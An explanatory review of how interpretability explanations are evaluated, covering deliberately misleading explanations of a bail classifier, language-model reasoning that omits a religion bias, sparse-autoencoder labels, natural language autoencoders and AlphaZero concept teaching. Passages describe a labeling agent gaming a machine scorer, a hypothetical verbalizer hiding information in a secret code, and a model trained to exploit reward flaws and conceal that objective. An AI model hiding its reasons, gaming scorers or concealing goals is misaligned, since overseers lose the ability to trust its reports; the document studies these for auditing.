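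### What people judge when an explanation "makes sense"

People usually can't see a model's calculations, so they compare an explanation with what they already know about the task. A birdwatcher will probably call "white head and yellow bill" a better reason than "water in the background" for the label "gull", even if the classifier relies on the water.

Researchers who use such ratings to choose between methods will favor those that produce the explanations people expect. Prompts can also favor expected explanations. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), language models explained their decisions by editing the input so that the decision would change. One type of prompt led to smaller edits that were closer to the evidence people consider important, but these edits changed the models' decisions less often. Larger models' edits were closer to that evidence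 and also changed the decisions more often, so explanations can become more convincing and more accurate at the same time.

### Bail rules without race or gender

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US courts had released on bail. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 attributes a classifier should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most often wanted to exclude race and gender, and most often wanted to include previous jail terms and missed court dates.

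Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring jail terms and missed court dates. It consisted of readable if-then rules, so they could also test whether people who knew how it worked would trust it. They generated three other sets of rules to imitate it, controlling which attributes each set contained.

In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the imitations. They then said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

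| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation with all four attributes | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation with none of the four | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation with only the expected attributes | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

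Each group had only about ten people, so the difference between 70% and 88% is one or two people. The gap between those groups and the other two is much larger, and participants' written reasons were also mostly about race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned all participants that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

Fidelity scores barely revealed the problem. The imitation with only the expected attributes scored 0.7 percentage points lower than the one with all four, a difference of about 56 defendants in a test set of roughly 8,000. The imitation with all four attributes also misdescribed the classifier, which used neither jail terms nor missed court dates, but it led most people to the right conclusion.

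### Why fidelity and clarity were not enough

Other attributes can carry much of the same information as race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a misleading explanation can even have perfect fidelity. In their example, $x_1$ is an attribute that people want the classifier to use, $x_2$ is one that they want it to ignore, and the two are equal for everyone in the data. The classifier $B$ and the explanation $E$ are

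$$B(x_1,x_2)=\mathbb{1}[x_2\ge 0], \qquad E(x_1,x_2)=\mathbb{1}[x_1\ge 0]$$

The explanation and the classifier always give the same output on this data, so fidelity is 100%. But for a person with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$, the explanation gives 1 and the classifier gives 0. If the two attributes were independent, and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, fidelity would drop to 50%.

The explanation is also very clear. It would pass a forward simulation test, because someone who used it to predict the classifier's answers for people in the data would be right every time. The reader is wrong only about what would happen if $x_2$ changed and $x_1$ did not, which is the question that matters to someone checking whether a classifier discriminates.

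The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. Lakkaraju and Bastani's second theorem concerns a classifier that people would not trust if they saw how it worked. It says that a potentially misleading explanation exists if

$$L+2\varepsilon_R+\varepsilon_A\le\varepsilon_+$$

- $L$ is the error of the best explanation with no restrictions on its attributes, meaning the share of cases in which it disagrees with the classifier.
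- $\varepsilon_R$ is how often the best model that uses only acceptable attributes disagrees with the classifier.
- $\varepsilon_A$ is the extra error from also restricting the explanation of that second model to acceptable attributes.
- $\varepsilon_+$ is the largest error that users will tolerate.

If the first three are 1%, 1% and 0.5%, the left side is 3.5%, so someone could mislead users who accept 95% fidelity. The theorem assumes that users judge an explanation by its fidelity and by which attributes it mentions, which is roughly what the law students did.

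These explanations were deliberately deceptive, and an ordinary method would not be designed to avoid race. But if two attributes fit the classifier's outputs about equally well, maximizing fidelity does little to favor the one the classifier uses, so an ordinary method could make the same substitution by accident.

Letting people ask questions may help. Six other students from the original group could explore different explanations, for example by asking how the classifier treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the classifier. Six people are too few to measure the benefit, and users also have to know which attribute to ask about.

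### Confidence in wrong predictions

Explanations can also make people too confident that a prediction is correct. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) showed people photographs with a classifier's prediction and an explanation, and asked how confident they were in the prediction. Each person saw five right predictions and five wrong ones. The researchers hid the class names so that people could not rely on what they knew about birds or other objects.

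Two of the methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, match parts of the photograph to parts of training photographs. Fifty people took part in each study. The table gives the percentage of predictions they judged correct.

| Explanation and images | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4 | 67.2 | 5.2 |
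| BagNet, birds | 75.6 | 57.6 | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8 | 55.2 | 15.6 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0 | 64.4 | 1.6 |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions in every study. Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. But they had no comparison group without explanations, because without class names that group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. Participants may have assumed that classifiers are usually right.

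A later experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), did include answers without explanations. In it, 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a language model's answers. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. The explanations gave reasons for the answers and did not describe how the model had reached them.

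People may accept a wrong prediction even when the explanation describes the classifier correctly, since a heatmap may accurately show which regions led to the mistake. HIVE's results for ProtoTree are more direct evidence of a misleading explanation. ProtoTree explains a prediction by showing which parts of the bird resemble parts of birds in training photographs. This is easy to understand, but people's ratings of the resemblance correlated at only 0.06 with the model's similarity scores. Readers who take "resemble" in its ordinary sense will therefore often be wrong about which parts the model matches.

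Participants in HIVE rated their understanding of the methods between "fair" and "good" on average, and their ratings fell slightly after they saw their scores. One participant, quoted in the supplementary material, had thought "I had a good idea of the model" and was surprised to have scored little better than guessing.

### A neuron with several clear meanings

Labels for a model's internal features can be just as misleading. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT. For neuron 221, the answer depended on where the sentences came from:

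- Among questions from the website Quora, the top examples asked about the meaning of songs.
- Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event.
- Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets, coats or briefcases.

A researcher who used only one of these collections would have found a clear label and ten sentences to support it. Other neurons behaved similarly, averaging 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections.

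Two annotators examined each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. The top examples did have something in common, but this was no evidence that the neurons were more meaningful than random directions.

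Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the layout of BERT's activation space, where similar sentences lie close together and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences furthest in any direction therefore tend to be close to each other and to share a topic or style. A different collection has different sentences at its edge, so the pattern changes. Annotators also varied a lot in how readily they saw patterns.

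Some directions may still have a stable meaning. For 1.9% of the neuron–word pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues tested, far more than chance would predict, the word became either steadily more common or steadily less common in all four collections as activation increased. But the ten strongest examples are a poor way to find a direction's stable meaning, because they may share a pattern unrelated to it.

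### Written reasoning that leaves out a cause

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested whether this reasoning omits things that affect the answer. They asked seven models to decide on job candidates, loans and university admissions. A language model wrote two versions of each application, meant to differ in only one attribute. The researchers flagged an attribute if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the tested model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

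In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 judged 2,500 loan applications, each in two versions that gave the applicant different religious affiliations. Its approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher, or about 92 more approvals, when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

In one pair, the applicant's finances were identical. The model rejected one version, and the reason given in its explanation was the debt-to-income ratio. It approved the other, with the explanation that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to suspect that religion mattered.

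Religion may not have decided all the other 87.6% of changed cases. Almost any added sentence might change a few borderline decisions, so the evidence for an effect is that more decisions changed in one direction than in the other. The two versions may also differ in unintended ways. An automated check for this problem removed 42% of the candidate attributes, but some flawed pairs may have passed.

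The method can also miss misleading reasoning. If a model mentions an attribute only to dismiss it as irrelevant, Arcuschin and colleagues count the attribute as cited, even if it did affect the decision.

### Which tests would expose these explanations?

Data of a different kind would reveal the flaws in the labels for neuron 221, but another thousand Quora questions might well have confirmed the label about songs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a similar problem with agreement between models. They simplified small language models trained on tasks such as matching brackets and completing code. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar kinds of input but less well on new kinds. The original sometimes handled new inputs that the simplified version got wrong, though in other cases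 the simplified version did better.

New data might not expose the bail rules. If race correlates with the same attributes among next year's defendants, the rules' fidelity will stay high. A better test changes a defendant's race in the input, leaves everything else the same, and counts how often the classifier's answer changes:

$$\text{change rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[m(x_i)\ne m(x_i')\big]$$

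Here $m$ is the classifier, $x_i$ is a defendant's record and $x_i'$ is the same record with a different race. Rules that never mention race imply a rate of zero, so any change in the classifier's answers contradicts them. Arcuschin and colleagues use paired loan applications in much the same way.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of language models' behavior by changing the models' inputs. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short program could return. One possible explanation was that the program's parameter names, "max" and "min", were misleading. When the researchers' system renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. Karvonen and colleagues still count only the measured effect of each edit as established. They do not treat such explanations as the full truth,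 because an explanation may miss other important causes.

Changing a model's input shows what affects its output, but not which internal feature is responsible. To find that out, researchers have to change the feature's value while keeping the input the same.

When Huang and colleagues did this with GPT-2 XL's neurons, they chose tasks that the model already solved perfectly, so that a failed intervention would be evidence against the label rather than a sign that the model couldn't do the task. If someone relied on a label that failed this test and changed that feature to remove a bias, the model's behavior would probably stay the same.

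## Can a language model stand in for the human reader?

A language model can stand in for the human reader on some tasks. In one comparison, a language model largely agreed with the researchers who ran the study about which SAE features have a recognizable pattern. But reading labels is a different task, and in another study a language model did much worse with labels written by human experts than with machine-written ones.

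### Why machines do the reading

The three experts who used DECODE made about 150 judgments each in two hours. At that speed, judging every feature in their SAE once would take more than 200 hours, and a language model has many layers that could each have an SAE. Paying other people to do it is expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that measuring the correlation between one label and one neuron of an image classifier costs about $600, because three raters have to check every image in the dataset. For 16,384 features, that would be nearly $10 million.

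Researchers therefore give the label to a language model and call the feature interpretable if the model predicts its activations well. This assumes that a person with the same label would do about as well, which can fail in several ways:

- The machine may be able to use a label that no person could. A list of 80 tokens and exceptions is easy for a language model to apply but hard for a person to keep in mind.
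- The machine may supply knowledge that the label lacks. If a bird feature has the label "*Larus* wing pattern", a language model probably knows that *Larus* is a genus of gulls. Many people don't, and the label tells them very little.
- The machine may misapply a label that a person would find clear.

Machine readers are also common in research on vision. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the two-image task from the human experiments, using a program that measures how closely each new image resembles the reference images. The program's scores correlated well with people's, and the researchers used it to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. The task involves no words, so the result supports replacing people as judges of visual patterns but not as readers of labels.

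### Finding the odd one out

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) also left out the labels. They showed a reader five short texts with some tokens highlighted. Four of the texts activated a feature about equally strongly, and the reader had to find the one that did not activate it, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

One study tested 56 features from four SAEs for a small language model. Human accuracy averaged 65%, rising to 78% for texts that activated the features most strongly. Across the features, human accuracy and Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy had a correlation of 0.84.

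With 56 features, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about 0.74 to 0.90. The people were Paulo and Belrose, who know far more about SAE features than most readers. In a smaller test on 40 features, two human raters' scores correlated at 0.87, while Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's. A language model may therefore be a better substitute for some people than for others.

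People found most features easier than the language model did, which is some reassurance that the model was not relying on convoluted patterns people can't see.

The result also depends on which model is used. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, and its correlation with people was 0.64. A method that needs much less compute converts the texts into vectors and checks whether the vectors of the activating texts are close together. Its correlation was only 0.48. Paulo and Belrose suspect that it gives too little weight to the highlighted tokens.

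### Errors in human ratings

Researchers usually check machine scores against human judgments, but human judgments contain errors too. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues had nine online raters check each of 300 images for simple concepts such as "lizard". The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, measured against the dataset's labels.

This matters most for rare concepts. If one image in a set of 1,000 shows a lizard, a rater with this error rate would falsely report lizards in about 130 others. A majority vote among three raters reduces the false reports, but they still far outnumber the correct ones.

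Oikarinen and colleagues instead calculate the probability that the concept is present. Suppose raters make independent errors at a rate $\eta$, and $\alpha$ of $m$ raters answer yes. If the probability was $\pi$ before anyone looked, the odds afterward are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{2\alpha-m}$$

With $\eta=0.13$ and $\pi=0.01$, the probability that the concept is present is 75% if all three answers are yes. If only two are yes, it is 6%, although a majority vote would count the concept as present.

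Random images would rarely contain a rare concept, so they also choose which images to show. They favor images that are likely to affect the correlation, judging by both the neuron's activation and a vision model's estimate of the concept, and then weight the results to correct for this selection. Better sampling cut the cost by a factor of about 30 and the probability calculation cut it by another factor of about 5, which reduced the estimated cost of the whole study from $108,000 to $720.

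A machine therefore still has a role in this human evaluation. In one version, the vision model also supplies the prior probability $\pi$, which can be as low as 0.001. If three raters all then saw the concept, its probability would rise to only 23%, so a confident mistake by the vision model could outweigh their answers.

### Labels from experts, an agent and a pipeline

None of these experiments tests whether a machine reads labels as people do. A study by Parkhamchuk and Payne, posted on the forum LessWrong, comes closer. They first examined the labels that Delphi, the automated pipeline, had produced for 50 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, and judged 19 unsatisfactory, including three that were correct but unreadable. One of those three used 89 words to list days of the week and tokens from time ranges. Their own version was "temporal information in formal event announcements".

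They then built an agent, a language model that could look up a feature's activations, write test sentences, change the feature's value and revise its label. For 27 features, they compared the agent's labels with Delphi's and with those of interpretability researchers who had similar tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the machine labels and also did the scoring for detection and fuzzing. The embedding score measures whether a label's vector is closer to those of texts that activate the feature than to those of other texts.

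| Measure | Delphi's labels | Agent's labels | Experts' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 85.1% | 80.9% | 58.0% |
| Fuzzing | 78.8% | 76.5% | 58.9% |
| Embedding | 87.5% | 87.5% | 85.9% |
| Average of the three | 83.8% | 81.6% | 67.6% |
| Features with the best score | 13 | 13 | 1 |

The experts may have written worse labels. Their label for one feature, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5% on detection, where guessing gives 50%. A score that far below chance suggests that the label misled the scorer, although Parkhamchuk and Payne report that it did well when they tested it by hand. Parkhamchuk and Payne themselves judged the experts' labels to be better, using criteria that the experts were trying to meet.

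Other features suggest that the score measures something besides accuracy. Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while the experts' label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. A careful reader using the experts' label would still answer yes to every text containing "so far", and could make extra mistakes only on texts containing the other two phrases. Unless such texts were common among the inactive examples, most of the drop must have come from how Claude Haiku 4.5 applied the longer label.

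Detection scores also don't measure whether an explanation correctly describes a feature's effect on the output. The experts said that another feature anticipates a next token related to applications, and their explanation scored 55%. Delphi's explanation, which described the input, scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are better described by their effect on the output.

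They also suggest an explanation based on the features themselves: many SAE features have no clean meaning, which limits how well any label can score. The experts' low scores are poor evidence for such a limit, since the experts may have scored badly for other reasons. A simple script that tried several labeling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent, so neither had reached the limit.

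The script also shows how an agent writes labels when a machine's score guides it. In one run, the agent tried 45 rephrasings of a label in a row for a gain of about 2%, without investigating the feature any further. Labels chosen this way will suit the scorer but may suit people less. How much less is unknown, because the study didn't have people predict activations from the three sets of labels.

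### From activations to paragraphs

Some newer methods skip individual features and translate a whole activation vector into text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a version that needs no questions. An NLA consists of two language models adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation.

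Training works as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
2. The researchers then take a new activation $h$ from a middle or late layer and insert it into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word's vector. The verbalizer writes an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
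3. The reconstructor reads only $z$ and outputs an estimate $\hat h$.
4. The reconstructor's weights change to reduce the error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for explanations that lead to smaller errors.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for many activations, with a penalty that discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point.

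The reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after the first step and 60% to 80% by the end of training.

This is an agreement test because it compares $\hat h$ with $h$ and never checks what the text says. Suppose the verbalizer replaced every word using a secret code $\pi$, and the reconstructor decoded the result before reading it. Writing $V$ for the verbalizer and $R$ for the reconstructor,

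$$R\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(V(h)))\big)=R(V(h))$$

so the reconstruction would be exactly as good, even if the text said "Paris" wherever it meant "Monday". Shuffling the labels on a surrogate leaves its fidelity unchanged for the same reason.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a related argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Even without a code, a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

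### Is the text readable, and is it true?

In some early runs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues skipped the first training step. The text became garbled while the reconstructions improved, so the finished NLAs are readable more because of that first step than because of the reconstruction score. Even with the first step, the writing got steadily worse during training.

The researchers tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text. But the test can't show that the explanations are true, because a paraphrase of a false statement is still false.

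Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge, judged a substantial share of the claims that NLA explanations made about the input text to be false, and this share stayed roughly constant as reconstruction improved. Claims about the general topic were more reliable than names or quotations. For example, the NLA explanation of a passage about Korean historical records included a source that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighboring tokens were also more likely to be true.

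Deleting a true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. False claims related to the topic helped the reconstruction more than unrelated ones did, as Šekrst and Geld's argument would predict, since the wrong Korean source still points the reconstructor toward Korean history. Such tests also need edits that change only one claim at a time. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which audits NLA explanations claim by claim, warns that broader edits can make the text look several times better grounded in the activation than it is.

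Claims about what a model is planning or believes are harder to check, because there is no passage to compare them with. One way to check them is to edit the explanation and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyming couplet, the NLA's explanation suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

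Perhaps this only made the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt offered a reward for even ones. The model usually gave an even number. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the explanation led to more odd numbers than adding a random vector did, even though the edit contained no number.

These experiments show that the reconstructor can turn words into directions with the expected effects. They are weaker evidence that the original explanation was true, because adding a direction can change a model's behavior even if the activation did not contain the concept being replaced. In the couplet experiment, replacing Opus 4.6's activation outright with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme.

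The best evidence that people can use the explanations comes from an investigation of a real fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations repeatedly described the user as a native speaker of that language, well before the model switched to it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

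But better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more useful text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether NLAs could reveal hidden knowledge, recognize that a hint had misled a model, and catch a fabrication. Performance improved on every test early in training, but extended training could make it worse on some.

### More than the input would reveal?

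Even a true explanation may tell the reader only what was in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all their tests of whether explanations contain known information. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) cite the same problem in *Building Better Activation Oracles* as a reason activation oracles are hard to evaluate.

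*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly with two older methods. LatentQA trains a language model to answer questions about activations, and Patchscopes inserts an activation into an ordinary prompt without extra training. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency. As a baseline, the same kind of model received the original text instead of the activations.

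| Model | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither method had higher average accuracy than the baseline. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the input text from Llama's activations. Answering from the recovered text worked about as well as LatentQA on most of the six question types, so LatentQA could also have been relying on input text recovered from the activations.

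They then taught Llama facts about invented people, which the model reading its activations did not know. When the facts fit the people's names, LatentQA identified their countries 72% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3%, and with invented countries it fell to zero. The reader had apparently been guessing from the names. (The activations may not have made these facts easy to read in any case. In a later version with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe was right only 18% to 38% of the time.)

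In the reverse experiment, the reader contained the invented facts and the model under study did not. LatentQA's accuracy should have been no better than guessing, but it reached 45% for favorite foods. The answers came from the reader rather than the model under study.

Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, which have a different training objective. An NLA can't copy its whole input, because its explanations are shorter than many of the texts it was trained on. But its verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study, so it may also draw on what that model has memorized.

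In one of the most impressive NLA results, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had auditing agents investigate a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data, while agents with SAEs could not do so reliably. The NLA's training data never mentioned the flaws, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the secretly trained model, which had been trained on text about them. The explanations could have come partly from what the verbalizer remembered of that text. They would still help an auditor, because the model under study learned the same information, but they would not show that the model was using it at that moment. The readers in this test were also language models, so the test does not measure how well people would do with the same explanations.

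One simple way to catch text that has little to do with the activation is to count how often a word appears where it is wrong. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this for models that were each associated with a particular word. Most words rarely appeared in the text for other models, but with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40% of the outputs where it was wrong. High accuracy on "book" was therefore much weaker evidence that the text reflected the activation than the same accuracy on a rarer word.

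Readers also need to know how far to trust a particular answer. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate how likely an oracle is to be right when it names a secret word. For free-text answers, the best-calibrated method was to sample twenty answers and see how many agreed. But an oracle that says "book" too often may say it in most of the twenty, so agreement can't rule out a habitual error.

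Anthropic already uses tools of this kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to audit Opus 4.6 before its release, and they treat the NLAs' text as a source of hypotheses to check by other methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and toward safety work that could be useful within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output may miss more. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations.

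## How can a method be tested on both criteria, and when is one enough?

Researchers can test both criteria in one experiment by checking whether explanations match the model better than random ones do, and whether people predict the model better with the real explanations than without them. The studies that come closest each lack an important control. Some uses need only one criterion. For example, an alarm that reads activations has to be right about the model, but nobody has to understand how it works.

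### A joint test

Suppose someone has labeled a feature of the bird classifier "red crest". A joint test would go like this:

1. State what the explanation claims, precisely enough that it could be wrong. Here, the claim might be that the feature is active when a photograph shows a red crest, and that raising its value makes the classifier more likely to answer "cardinal".
2. Measure agreement on photographs that nobody used to write the label, including some chosen because they show red crests. Then raise the feature's value and see whether the answers change as claimed.
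3. Subtract the score of the best random baseline.
4. Randomly assign readers to see real labels, shuffled labels or no labels, along with the same example photographs.
5. Have the readers predict the classifier's answers on new photographs.

In step 3, if $A$ is the agreement score, the result is

$$\text{net agreement}=A(\text{explanation})-\max_{b}A(b)$$

where the baselines $b$ include shuffled labels, random features, an untrained network and rules that ignore the label, all chosen in advance.

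The method passes if net agreement is clearly above zero and readers with real labels clearly outperform both other groups. If it passes only on agreement, the label may be correct but hard to use. If it passes only on the readers' predictions, the label may be helping for another reason, such as revealing the true species.

Step 5 also depends on agreement, since readers are trying to match the classifier's real answers. But it can't replace step 2, because a misleading explanation like the bail rules can still lead readers to correct predictions on ordinary cases. So the new cases should include altered inputs on which a plausible but wrong explanation would give a different answer from the classifier's.

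### How many judgments does it take?

Suppose readers without labels are right 55% of the time, and researchers want to detect a rise to 65%. They use the usual 5% significance level and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the rise is real. Each group then needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}=\frac{7.84\times(0.2475+0.2275)}{0.01}\approx 373$$

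independent judgments, where $p_1=0.55$ and $p_2=0.65$. The number depends heavily on the size of the difference. Detecting a rise to 75% takes only about 86 judgments per group, while a rise to 60% takes about 1,530.

The joint test is harder to pass because readers with real labels must outperform two groups. If both groups are right 55% of the time, 373 judgments per group give only about a 69% chance that both comparisons will be significant. About 470 judgments per group would raise the chance back to 80%.

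These figures assume that every judgment comes from a different person. Two answers from one reader are usually more alike than answers from two readers, because some people are better at the task. If each reader makes $m$ judgments and the correlation between judgments by the same reader is $\rho$, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With $\rho=0.1$, the original comparison needs:

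| Judgments per reader | Readers per group | Judgments per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 373 | 373 |
| 10 | 71 | 710 |
| 20 | 55 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 41 | 4,100 |

Asking each reader more questions therefore helps less and less. However many judgments each reader makes, the study needs at least $373\rho$ readers per group, or about 37. The figure of 37 relies on an assumed value of $\rho$, which a pilot study could estimate.

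In Colin and colleagues' experiments with heatmaps, about 30 people per group made 21 predictions each. At $\rho=0.1$, each group's 630 predictions give about as much information as 210 independent ones, which is enough to detect a difference of roughly 13 percentage points between groups.

If every reader sees labels for the same ten features, the result applies mostly to those ten, even with hundreds of readers.

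### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested both criteria in chess. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search explores how play might continue.

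The researchers looked for concepts in the form of directions in the network's activation space. They compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines from its search, and solved

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t$$

where $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the better and worse lines. The solution $v$ is a direction that is stronger throughout the better line. Minimizing $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of its components, favors directions with few nonzero components. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

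Many of these directions were useless or applied to only one position. To filter these out, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. It improved significantly less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts, and a check for novelty against human games removed 27.1% of those left.

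The teaching test therefore used new positions and a random baseline. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, also reports that AlphaZero solved more puzzles on a known strategic theme when the researchers pushed its activations along the direction for that theme. More accurate directions tended to help more. But the themes came from an existing puzzle collection, so this result supports the method rather than the particular concepts the grandmasters later learned.

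Four of the world's top grandmasters then solved puzzles for three or four concepts each, usually with four puzzles per concept. They studied the continuations AlphaZero had calculated for those puzzles, then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw names for the concepts, and an answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a weakening pawn move and then retreated the bishop, while the grandmaster moved it straight to its final square.

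| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because a total gain of 11 puzzles with this mix of rises and falls implies a standard error across concepts of at least about 0.32. The 95% confidence interval for the average gain is therefore at least as wide as 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles. The evidence still points to an improvement, but it is much weaker than the reported error suggests.

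The larger problem is that the experiment with people had no control group. The grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. The test on the earlier version of AlphaZero included a comparison with random positions, and the test on grandmasters could have included a comparison too. For example, each player could have studied half of the concepts and then solved new puzzles for all of them. If scores rose equally on the concepts they had not studied, the gain would not be specific to any concept.

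Strong players can also learn from a machine's games without anyone extracting concepts from it. Bau Lab's *Week 10*, a set of course notes, describes a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues of 5.8 million moves by professional Go players, whose decisions improved after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A chess study could measure how much the extracted concepts add by including a comparison group that studies ordinary AlphaZero games.

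### Finding a behavior that someone planted

In an audit, readers have to work out what is wrong with a model, which is harder than predicting what it will do next. Researchers can score the audit if they planted the fault themselves. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in its reward system, and to conceal that objective. Four teams of researchers who did not know the objective audited the model, and three of them found it.

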